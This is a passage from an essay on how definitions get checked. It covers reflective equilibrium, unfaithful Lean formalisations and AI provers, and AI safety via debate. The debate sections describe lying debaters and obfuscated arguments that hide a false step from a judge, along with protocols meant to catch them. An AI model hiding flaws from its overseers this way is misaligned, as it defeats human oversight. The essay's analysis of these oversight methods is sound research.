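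Suppose a judge starts out thinking that all five people lied. Neither definition fits her verdicts, because the first clears Dev and the second clears Ben. The model gives each combination of principles and commitments (the sentences she accepts) a score:

0.35 × account + 0.55 × simplicity + 0.1 × faithfulness.

Each part is at most 1. Account measures how closely the principles match her current commitments. Simplicity is high when a few principles have many consequences, and faithfulness is high when she has kept most of her original commitments. If she has given up k of them, faithfulness is 1 − (k/7)², where 7 is the number of sentences in the network.

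The model alternates between two steps. It chooses the principles with the best score given her current commitments, and then the commitments with the best score given those principles. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, it first adopts definition 2, with "Ann lied" as an extra principle, and gives up the verdict that Ben lied. It then drops the extra principle for the sake of simplicity, and finally the verdict about Ann too. The judge now has a single definition that fits everything she believes, at the cost of two of her original verdicts. The score is

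0.35 + 0.55 + 0.1 × (1 − (2/7)²) ≈ 0.992.

She could just as easily have ended with definition 1, by giving up her verdicts on Dev and Eve. Both outcomes have the same score, and a random choice early in the run decides between them. At the start she had counterexamples to both definitions, but whichever one she adopts, she will find that it fits all her verdicts and that the other has a counterexample. So the good fit at the end is poor evidence for the definition she adopted.

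The result also depends on the weights. If she keeps all five verdicts and lists them as her principles, the list scores only 0.820. But if simplicity and faithfulness swapped weights, the list would score 0.967 and each of the two end states 0.955. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix the weights, whether the weights should depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose her own.

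Their general results are encouraging on other points. They prove that the process always stops and that no step lowers the score. In 500 simulations with random starting commitments, 95 per cent ended with the highest possible score. Of those, 75 per cent were "full" equilibria, in which the principles imply all of the person's commitments and nothing else. With randomly varied weights, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. The simulations show how often the process reaches the model's target, but they can't show that someone who reaches it has a correct definition.

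Changing one's verdicts can still be an improvement. Suppose the judge at first accepts definition 2 and believes that Ann, Ben and Cara lied. These beliefs contradict each other, since definition 2 implies that Ben didn't lie. The model resolves the contradiction by moving her to definition 1. A rule against ever changing her standard would have left the contradiction in place.

The judge can write down her verdicts before she reads a proposed definition, then count how many she has changed after accepting it. For each change, she can ask whether she has any reason for it other than that the definition requires it. This is especially useful if the Proposer is persuasive.

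The method doesn't lead different judges to agree either. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, 2023) modelled a community in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how members deliberated, the community had great difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria.

### When a new definition changes the subject

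A judge may ask what lying is, get a definition on which Ben told no lie, and wonder whether it answers her question. P. F. Strawson pressed a similar objection against Carnap in 1963. He thought that offering a scientific explication to someone puzzled by an everyday concept was like offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, handy for many jobs, while special tools do particular jobs better. That is a good answer for someone with a particular job to do, but it helps Strawson's questioner less, because he wanted to understand the everyday concept itself.

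Herman Cappelen replies to this type of objection in *Fixing Language* (2018). He denies that a definition changes the subject whenever it changes what a word applies to, because a word can apply to different things at different times and still be used to discuss the same topic. Astronomers applied "planet" to different things in 1990 and 2010, yet we can naturally report that both groups said Jupiter was the largest planet. Cappelen also doubts that we have much control over what our words mean, since this depends on their history and on how other people use them. If he is right, a Judge who accepts a definition may change her own standard without changing what the word means.

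Cappelen's reply shows that some revisions keep the topic, but it gives the Judge no formula for telling which ones do. Haslanger suggests that a revised concept may keep the old word if its central functions stay the same, for example if it still helps to explain the main things people used the word to describe. She adds a political condition but finds it much harder to state in general, because the effects of taking over a word depend on who uses it and why. Judges can also disagree about which functions are central. Strawson's questioner, for example, would probably not have chosen the functions that matter to a scientist.

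Repeated revisions make this harder. If each new version of a definition changes a different 2 per cent of the original verdicts, no single step looks like a change of subject, but after 30 steps 60 per cent of the verdicts are different. Beisbart and colleagues' model partly guards against this because it always measures faithfulness against the original commitments, not the latest ones. One reason they give for including faithfulness is that the original commitments determine the topic. But faithfulness has a weight of only 0.1, so simplicity can easily outweigh it.

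### Real divisions in the world

On a realist view, the focus on judges is mistaken, because a definition can be correct whatever anyone thinks of it. A goldsmith in 1700 knew gold as a heavy yellow metal that doesn't rust. If somebody had told her that gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons, that would have been true even if every goldsmith in Europe had rejected it.

David Lewis developed this idea in a 1983 paper, "New Work for a Theory of Universals". He held that some properties, which he called natural, mark real similarities between things. He thought that when several possible meanings fit people's use of a word about equally well, the word has the most natural one. Brian Weatherson's defence of knowledge as justified true belief relies on this idea. If justified true belief is a much more natural category than its rivals, "knowledge" could mean justified true belief even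 though that definition conflicts with our verdict about Smith.

Theodore Sider goes further in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). He imagines a universe filled with two fluids, one red and one blue, that meet at a flat boundary. Its inhabitants have no words for red and blue, and instead divide things along a slanted line that puts some of each fluid on either side. Everything they say about their own categories may be true, yet they seem to be missing something, because they haven't noticed where the real boundary is.

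Realism may also apply to social categories. Haslanger (2005) argues in *What are we talking about?* that the intuitions of ordinary speakers needn't settle what "race" and "gender" refer to. She draws on semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside speakers' heads. Some readers of Gallie understand his exemplar similarly. On their reading, the tradition of democratic revolts and reforms helps fix what "democracy" refers to, much as samples of gold help fix what "gold" refers to. All the rival parties could then be wrong about what democracy is, although Gallie himself saw no general principle for choosing between them.

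If the realists are right about a concept, "this definition is correct" means the same thing whoever the judge is, as "this solution is correct" does in Sudoku. Majority voting could still be circular, but the circularity would come from the panel, not the concept. A judge who changed her verdicts to fit a bad definition would be mistaken.

But there can be a fact of the matter without a way to check it, as Turing's result about halting programs shows. The goldsmith couldn't count protons, and scientists learned to measure an element's atomic number only after Henry Moseley's X-ray experiments of 1913 and 1914. By then they had a theory that explained why the number mattered. Sider advises trusting the concepts that our most successful theories can't do without. So a Judge who wants to know whether a definition follows a real division has to rely again on the slow test of fruitfulness, waiting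 to see how well theories that use the definition do.

Lewis suggested another measure, the length of a concept's shortest definition using only perfectly natural properties, such as those of fundamental physics. Nobody can define "deception" in those terms. Even if somebody could, comparing two concepts would mean finding the shortest definition of each, which is at least as hard as minimising Boolean formulas.

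The world may also contain more divisions than we have words for. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that people had been using "jade" for two minerals, now called jadeite and nephrite. Chemists can test which of the two a stone is made of, but they can't determine by testing whether "jade" should mean jadeite, nephrite or either one. Jewellers still use it for both.

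## Mathematics has a mechanical checker for proofs but not for definitions

Mathematics ought to be the easiest place to check a definition, because its concepts are exact, mathematicians mostly agree about what follows from what, and programs called proof assistants can check proofs. In Lean, one of the most popular proof assistants, a mathematician writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step of the proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or how long it took to find. A Lean proof is therefore a certificate in the full sense, much like a completed Sudoku grid.

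But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If the definitions in that statement don't mean what their author intended, the kernel can accept a correct proof of a theorem about something else.

### A shop that never makes a loss

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type. Subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another therefore has to give a natural number, even for 2 − 3, and Lean's designers chose 0. They also made 1/0 equal to 0. These conventions only stipulate what "−" and "/" mean in cases that ordinary arithmetic leaves out, so they don't lead to contradictions, but they can distort a definition.

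Suppose somebody writes that a shop makes a loss if its takings minus its costs are below zero, and treats both amounts as natural numbers:

```
def MakesLoss (takings costs : ℕ) : Prop := takings - costs < 0

theorem no_losses (t c : ℕ) : ¬ MakesLoss t c := Nat.not_lt_zero _
```

The second line states that no shop ever makes a loss, and its proof is that no natural number is below zero. A shop that takes £2 and spends £3 has takings − costs = 0, so by this definition it breaks even. The proof is correct, but the definition doesn't match what "loss" means. It would if it used integers, which include negative numbers, or if the condition were "takings < costs".

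Division by zero can have the opposite effect and make a true claim false. No real numbers x and y satisfy

1/x + 1/y = 1/(x + y).

Multiplying out gives x² + xy + y² = 0, which holds only if x and y are both 0, and then the fractions don't exist. But in Lean, x = 0 and y = 1 is a solution, because the equation becomes 0 + 1 = 1. If the formal statement doesn't require x and y to be nonzero, it can be disproved in Lean even though the intended theorem is true.

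### Translating definitions

Translating ordinary mathematics into a formal language is called formalisation, or autoformalisation when an AI system does it. *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs* (Zhang, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested how well language models could translate 86 machine-learning definitions, 56 of them from Wikipedia and 30 from research papers, into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. GPT-4o, the best-known model in the test, produced output that Isabelle accepted for 11 per cent of the Wikipedia definitions in the test set and 13 per cent of those from papers, compared with 25 per cent on a standard set of simpler problems.

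Many of the failures were trivial. For example, the model often used real numbers without loading the library that defines them. Once the researchers loaded the right libraries, the figure for Wikipedia rose to 35 per cent.

These figures count only whether Isabelle could read a definition, not whether the definition was faithful. One of the examples is the Bradley–Terry model, in which item i beats item j with probability

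pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ),

where the p's are positive scores. GPT-4o's version failed because it hadn't loaded the real numbers. It also left out the condition that the scores are positive, and Isabelle would not have objected to that. With scores of 2 and −1, the "probability" is 2.

Newer models write valid code much more reliably than GPT-4o, but faithfulness is harder to fix. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. Contributors have so far corrected 291 statements that did not match their intended meaning.

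| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or omitting part of the source | 140 | Leaving out a hypothesis, which made the statement false |
| Overlooking how Lean represents something | 103 | Forgetting that 0 is a natural number or that 2 − 3 = 0 |
| Missing an unstated convention in the source | 23 | Writing "for all N" where the source meant "for all large enough N" |
| Copying a mistake that crept into the literature | 15 | Writing "exactly" where an earlier paper had "at most" |
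| Misusing Lean's syntax | 9 | Putting a bracket in the wrong place |
| Formalising a source that was itself mathematically wrong | 1 | An imprecise problem of Paul Erdős's |

Several of the errors were in definitions. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which every coefficient is odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, so the coefficients of 1 + x from x² onwards are all 0, which is even. Every polynomial has zero coefficients like these, so none satisfied the definition, and any theorem about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" would have been vacuously true.

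Another contributor needed to say that some pieces of a group together contain every element of the group, and used the notion of "partition" from Lean's library. For subgroups, that notion requires only that the pieces generate the whole group. The even numbers and the multiples of 3 generate all the integers, since 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 1. A reader of the statement would have had to look up the definition of "partition", and then the definitions it depends on. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, describes conjectures about these sequences as relatively safe because they rarely depend on long chains of library definitions.

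### Judging whether a translation is faithful

Every contribution to the DeepMind collection needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Even so, a later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Seven differed slightly from the originals but were still valid problems and at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three made weaker claims than the originals.

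Reviewers judge faithfulness mainly by reading the two versions side by side. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a set of 68 open conjectures. An AI pipeline formalised the 18 that nobody had formalised yet, and one of the authors then read each of them. Language models can point out likely discrepancies, but *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) calls automating this judgement a fundamental challenge.

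Contributors to the DeepMind collection can also test a new definition by proving small facts about it. The collection contains 2,144 such test statements. The statement "1 + x has odd coefficients" would have exposed the faulty definition immediately, because nobody could have proved it.

Proving such facts tests the definition on cases, and the computer checks what the definition implies about each one. The Judge still has to think of the cases and supply her own verdicts.

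### AI systems that prove the wrong statement

A program that searches for any proof of a statement will often first find one that exploits a loophole, since such proofs tend to be short. DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof, its AI theorem prover, on the whole collection described in *Formal Conjectures*. According to the paper, the proofs and disproofs AlphaProof finds mostly reveal faulty statements.

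One was a draft of a question by Erdős and András Hajnal about colouring infinite graphs. One paper required certain parts of the graph to need at most countably many colours. A paper by Erdős the following year omitted "at most", and the draft followed that version. AlphaProof then found a trivial solution, which helped show that the wording was wrong.

In another case the error was harmless. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 from a formal statement that contained an unintended extra assumption. A proof that relied on the assumption would have proved a weaker claim, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

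Sometimes the original problem is unclear. In January 2026, the AI system Aristotle produced a formal proof for Erdős Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. But when the first proof appeared, the wording on the Erdős website was too vague to show what Erdős had meant. Lean could confirm the proof, but people had to decide which question it needed to answer.

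So a strong prover is useful for finding errors in definitions. If it finds an absurdly easy proof, a mathematician can usually see within minutes what went wrong. If it finds no proof, the statement may be faithful, or it may contain an error that leaves it just as hard to prove. A flaw that makes an open problem only somewhat easier is probably the most dangerous kind, because the proof will look like a real achievement.

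### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It also published a Lean proof, whose formal statement came from the DeepMind collection with only technical changes. This is a good approach because other people wrote the statement before OpenAI announced a proof, so the Proposer couldn't choose convenient definitions.

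In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that they differ. In one step, the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result uses five more, so it is weaker, and it is proved by a different argument.

They give a simpler example of this. A user gives a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but the user's proof is still wrong.

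Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But someone who reads the paper to understand why the theorem is true can't rely on the Lean check. The same would apply if a paper introduced a new concept and its Lean code defined a slightly different one.

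On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many of the Lean statements a mathematician has compared with the manuscripts. OpenAI has said the level of verification varies.

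Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Some of the revisions clarified claims and hypotheses. Lean would catch a sign error that invalidated a formalised proof, but it would not detect that a manuscript had left out a hypothesis included in the Lean statement.

OpenAI gave more detail about review in an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it published in August, also with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a file in the release lists the Lean statement of each of 12 main results. Anyone checking the translation can therefore read those 12 statements and the definitions they use instead of 249 pages. The same file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed",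 which presumably means that AI agents did the review.

### How "computable" got its definition

In the 1930s mathematicians settled on a precise definition of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules, without ingenuity, given unlimited time and paper. They needed it to prove that some problems can't be solved by any mechanical method. They had no proof assistant, and the definition has lasted for 90 years.

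Alonzo Church proposed that these are the functions definable in his lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of other functions. Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter Church wrote to his former student Stephen Kleene in November 1935. Martin Davis discusses the letter in *Why Gödel Didn't Have Church's Thesis* (1982). Gödel suggested starting from axioms that stated the generally accepted properties of calculation. Church replied that he would prove that the lambda calculus covered any definition Gödel could offer that seemed even partly satisfactory.

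Kleene later recalled that he had tried to refute Church's proposal as soon as he heard it. The standard attack works like this. Suppose a definition allows the functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and that you can compute this list. Let

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

Suppose you can compute a list of all the functions that a definition of computability covers. You can then compute a function g that differs from every function on the list, so the definition has missed g. When Kleene found that this attack fails against Church's definition, he became a supporter overnight. Some lambda expressions never produce an answer for some inputs, and there is no mechanical way to weed them out, so nobody can compute the list that the attack needs.

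Gödel was harder to convince. In 1934 he had described another class of functions, the general recursive functions, defined by systems of equations. Church and Kleene proved that this class contains the same functions as Church's. Gödel later said that in 1934 he had not been at all convinced that his own definition covered everything.

Alan Turing's argument convinced him. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing considered a human clerk who calculates on squared paper, and argued for limits on what the clerk can do:

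- The clerk uses finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart.
- The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at once. You can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
- The clerk has finitely many relevant states of mind.
- In each step, the clerk changes a symbol or moves a limited distance, and the state of mind and the visible symbols determine which.

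Turing then showed that a simple machine can imitate any clerk who works within these limits. He also outlined a proof that his machines compute the same functions as Church's calculus.

I think Turing's argument persuaded people because it replaced one difficult judgement with several easier ones. It is hard to say whether the lambda calculus captures everything a person could calculate, but fairly easy to say whether a clerk can take in a million squares at a glance. The rest of the argument is a proof. Turing acknowledged that the argument still relied on judgement, writing that all such arguments are fundamentally "appeals to intuition" and for that reason "rather unsatisfactory mathematically".

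The easier judgements can be wrong too. In a note from 1972, Gödel objected that the mind keeps developing, so Turing's assumption of finitely many states might not hold for everything a mathematician can do. He still accepted Turing's definition for mechanical procedures. Emil Post, who published a similar analysis in 1936, thought it was a mistake to call Church's proposal a definition, because doing so hid a hypothesis about people that needed continual testing.

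### Why agreement isn't proof

The agreement between Church's, Gödel's and Turing's definitions is good evidence that they are correct. They look very different, so it would be a surprising coincidence if they all left out exactly the same functions. But a proof that several definitions are equivalent shows only that they are either all correct or all wrong.

The primitive recursive functions, an earlier class, show the danger. They are the functions that a program can compute if it fixes the number of repetitions of each loop before that loop starts. Logicians also define the class by building functions up from a few simple ones, and the two definitions are provably equivalent. The class includes addition, multiplication, powers and practically every other function needed in ordinary arithmetic.

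Yet it leaves out some functions that anyone could compute in principle. Multiplication is repeated addition, taking powers is repeated multiplication, and you can continue the series forever. Let A(n) be the result of applying the nth operation in the series to n and n. Then A(1) = 1 + 1 = 2, A(2) = 2 × 2 = 4 and A(3) = 3³ = 27, while A(4) has about 8 × 10¹⁵³ digits. The rule for computing A is mechanical, but A eventually grows faster than every primitive recursive function. Wilhelm Ackermann published a function of this kind in 1928.

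So two equivalent definitions can share an omission, even with a long list of successful examples. People have looked for an omission in Church's definition since the 1930s, and nobody has found one that is generally accepted. That failed search is a much better reason for confidence than the equivalence proofs alone.

### Definitions of secure encryption

Cryptographers have a harder task, because their definitions have to anticipate what an attacker might do. They can't prove that a system is secure until they have defined "secure". Phillip Rogaway argues in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004) that the emergence of definitions changed the field more than new algorithms or proofs did.

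In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the owner of the secret key can decrypt it. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of security based on a game. The attacker chooses two messages and receives the encryption of one of them, chosen at random. The system is secure if no efficient attacker can identify the encrypted message noticeably more than half the time. Another definition requires that an encrypted message reveal nothing useful about its contents. Cryptographers proved that the two definitions are equivalent.

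Both definitions leave out an attacker who can learn something about how other messages decrypt. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher described such an attack on software that protected web traffic. An attacker could decrypt a message she had intercepted by sending a server around a million altered messages and observing which ones it rejected as badly formed. Researchers had already proposed a stronger definition, now known as IND-CCA, which lets the attacker ask for decryptions. She can ask about any message except the challenge, which is the one she is trying to identify, because seeing it decrypted would always let her win.

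Cryptographers had written this exception in several ways and treated the versions as interchangeable. Mihir Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz, in *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA* (2015), showed that for public-key encryption they are not all equivalent. One difference is whether the ban covers only the requests the attacker makes after receiving the challenge or her earlier ones too. This seems harmless, because she doesn't know what the challenge will be when she makes the earlier requests.

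A made-up system, built from a secure one, shows why this matters. The owner of the key chooses a random secret message w. Encrypting w always gives the special ciphertext "0", while the original method encrypts every other message. (The public key contains a scrambled version of w, which lets the encryption program recognise w without revealing it.) The attacker first asks for the decryption of "0" and learns w. She then plays the game with w and some other message, and always wins because the challenge is "0" exactly when w was encrypted.

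If the ban applies only after the challenge, this attack is legal and the system is insecure. If the ban also covers earlier requests, she has broken the rules whenever the challenge turns out to be "0". When those games count as losses, she wins only half the time, which is no better than guessing. An attacker who never asks about "0" can't find w. The system is therefore secure under this version of the definition.

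Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz also found that the versions are equivalent for key encapsulation, a related task in which the encryption program generates a random key. The attacker doesn't choose any messages, so she has no opportunity to use w.

A proof assistant could check both results, but it could not determine which version cryptographers should use for public-key encryption. The stricter one seems better to me, because a real attacker might well decrypt "0" on Monday and recognise it on Tuesday. But that argument depends on what attackers can do, and somebody who knew of a good reason why this couldn't happen might reasonably choose the weaker version.

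### What a computer can check about a definition

The faulty definition of "loss" passes some mechanical checks, and others reveal the problem to anyone who knows what a loss is.

| Question | What a proof assistant can do | For "takings − costs < 0" in natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the definition well formed? | Check it automatically | Yes |
| What does it imply about one case? | Compute the answer or check a proof | Takings of 2 and costs of 3 are not a loss |
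| What follows from it in general? | Check a proof, if someone finds one | No shop ever makes a loss |
| Is it equivalent to another definition? | Check a proof or a counterexample | It is not equivalent to "takings < costs" |
| Does it mean what its author intended? | Nothing directly | No, but only someone who understands "loss" can tell |
| Is it a good concept for the purpose? | Nothing directly | A tax office and a shopkeeper may want to count different costs |

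Checking consequences and equivalence can still be impractical, because somebody has to find the proofs, and no algorithm can find them in every case. But when an AI system finds one, the Judge doesn't have to trust the system. She could ask it for 100 consequences of a proposed definition, each with a Lean proof, and look for any that are absurd, such as "No shop ever makes a loss". She would need to be careful about who chooses the consequences, since a Proposer who wants a bad definition to pass could pick 100 sensible ones.

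Lean can also confirm that a definition makes a particular theorem provable, which is a small part of the definition's fruitfulness. The Judge can't use Lean to determine whether the theorem is interesting or what people will later discover with the definition.

For a concept such as deception, someone would first have to write a formal model in which agents have beliefs and intentions. Lean could then check proofs of what a definition of deception implies about those agents. Before the Judge could use those theorems to learn about a real AI system, she would have to determine whether "belief" in the formal model corresponds to anything inside a language model.

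## Helping the judge with critics, debate and evidence about the proposer

A Judge may overlook a counterexample, misjudge a case, have to wait years for evidence that a definition is fruitful, or apply a standard that other competent judges reject. Other people and AI systems can help her, though much more with some of these problems than with others.

### Critics

Overlooked counterexamples are the easiest problem to fix. In the example with 30 features, a critic who finds the one faulty row can show it to the Judge, who then checks one case instead of a billion. She doesn't need to trust the critic, because she can check the case herself.

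She does need to trust the critic's silence. Suppose half of the definitions she receives are correct, and the critic finds a counterexample to 70 per cent of the incorrect ones. When the critic finds nothing, the probability that the definition is correct is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 77 per cent.

If the critic finds 99 per cent of the faulty definitions, the figure is 99 per cent. The Judge can estimate the critic's success rate by including definitions in which she has planted errors, although these may be easier to find than real ones.

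Critics also raise bad objections, as language models often did in the counterexample game. Someone then has to explain what is wrong with the objection, and that reply may also be flawed.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed following this chain of objections to its end. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the winner the one that said the most that was true and useful. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

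In one example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Each side gives only its strongest reply, so the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both sides argue as well as possible, the result on that path shows who is right overall.

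Irving and colleagues make this precise with PSPACE, the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve using memory at most polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and coNP, because an algorithm can try the possible certificates one at a time, reusing the same memory.

The answer to any question q in PSPACE is "yes" exactly when a statement of this form is true:

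there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) accepts.

H is an efficient algorithm, and the number of steps is at most polynomial in the length of q. In the debate, Alice argues for "yes" and chooses each x that follows "there is", while Bob argues for "no" and chooses each x that follows "for every". If the statement is true, Alice can keep it true at every turn, whatever Bob replies, so H accepts at the end. If it is false, Bob can keep it false in the same way. The judge only has to run H once.

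Counting primes shows how much work this can save. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the three. Alice divides it into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the two. After two more challenges she is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that 15 is 3 × 5. A debate about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 challenges, and the judge still tests only one number.

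Debate also makes it easier to refute the claim that a definition is the shortest correct one. Bob names a shorter definition, and Alice has to name a case that it gets wrong. The judge checks that case, so nobody has to confirm Bob's definition in every case.

### What the theorem assumes about the judge

In the theorem, H can't be mistaken, because Irving and colleagues start from a problem, such as counting primes, and choose an H that gives the right verdict on the last question. With definitions, we start from a Judge whose final verdicts may be wrong. If she is wrong about some type of case, perfect debaters will exploit the mistake, and the winning definition will agree with it.

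In the original debate experiment, the judge could rely on real pixels from the image. Irving and colleagues trained a program to act as the judge and recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won for 88.9 per cent of the images, even though the liar could pick whichever false digit worked best. When the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4 per cent.

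Making the Proposer commit in advance would help with definitions too. In the counterexample game, the raters disagreed about what a definition of "accuse" implied. If the Proposer first had to say what the definition implied about some standard cases, it couldn't switch to a different reading later.

The debaters also couldn't lie about the pixels. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the debaters can't lie about what they reveal. For example, two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

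They also worry that human judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and may lose track of a long debate even if they can follow each step. Still, a judge can sometimes check reasoning about things she doesn't understand. If the debaters agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, she can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what any of these things are. This doesn't help with case verdicts, because someone who doesn't know what zugzwang is can't judge whether a position is an example of it.

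### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The theorem lets Alice and Bob compute anything, but real debaters have limits. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice can give a long argument that contains a false step, and Bob may be unable to find the step even if he is sure the conclusion is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. It covers questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that someone can check with the help of human judgements, provided the argument doesn't depend too heavily on any small part. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

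Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of the 99 relevant papers support it. If she says that 66 do but most actually don't, she must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her, without having read any of them beforehand. But if she says that 50 papers support it, a single false one could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance might be only 1 in 50. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right.

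Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 in the first example and 50 in the second. Bob's chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend the sub-claim he picked in the same way, and after d levels a human judges one small claim directly. A false answer therefore fails with probability at least

1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements. The 2025 protocol gave guarantees only on average over many questions, whereas in the new one honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does.

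A definition that has to be right in every case is hard to defend under these rules. If Alice argues row by row that it is right, an error in any one row would overturn her conclusion. With 30 features, ρ is 1,073,741,824, so her argument would be too sensitive and she would lose even if her definition were perfect. She could still win with a proof of only a few steps, if one exists.

She could also claim less, for example that the definition is right in at least 90 per cent of cases, while putting the true figure at 95. If the claim is false, more than 5 of those 95 percentage points are errors, so Bob has a better than 1 in 19 chance of finding an error by picking at random from the cases she says are right. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if Bob and the judge can learn about the sub-claims only by asking for human verdicts. (If Bob already knows where the definition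 fails, he can say so.) Like the sampling test, debate can therefore easily check that a definition is almost always right, but not that it is always right.

The judge may not have to read much, though she still has to be right about what she reads. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that an idealised judge can decide any debate of the PSPACE kind after reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

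### A debate about a magician

Suppose Alice proposes that you deceive someone if you intentionally get them to believe something you believe is false. The debate over whether this correctly analyzes the ordinary word "deceive" goes like this.

1. Bob gives a counterexample. A magician gets her audience to believe that a card is in the deck when it is up her sleeve. According to the definition she deceives them, but Bob says she doesn't.
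2. Alice says that she does deceive them, harmlessly, and that they paid for it.
3. Bob says that they agreed to be fooled. A boxer who agrees to a fight isn't assaulted when his opponent hits him, and the audience isn't deceived either.
4. Alice says that the boxer is still hit. She thinks "deceive" works like "hit" and not like "assault".

The judge now has to decide whether people who agreed to be fooled have been deceived, and so whether "deceive" is more like "hit" or more like "assault". Alice and Bob already disagreed about this when Bob first mentioned the magician. They agree about where the card is, what the audience believes and what the magician intends, so they have no further fact to reveal to the judge.

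The debate has still been useful because it raised a case that the judge might have overlooked and showed that her decision depends on whether consent matters. Irving and colleagues would also let a debater argue that a question can't be settled, so Bob could win by showing that the word's ordinary meaning doesn't settle whether it applies to magicians. They suggest asking the judge for her opinion after each statement. If she is still changing her mind at the end, the debate hasn't worked.

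Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods assume a single person can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask. For many research questions, experts will still disagree about some subtasks. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up a task is worthwhile as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true.

A longer debate about magicians probably wouldn't help the judge, but knowing what the definition is for might. If a company wants a definition for auditing chatbots that play fictional characters, it has a reason to exclude users who agreed to be fooled. The judge would then be assessing an explication, and she would need to know how well the audits work with each version of the definition.

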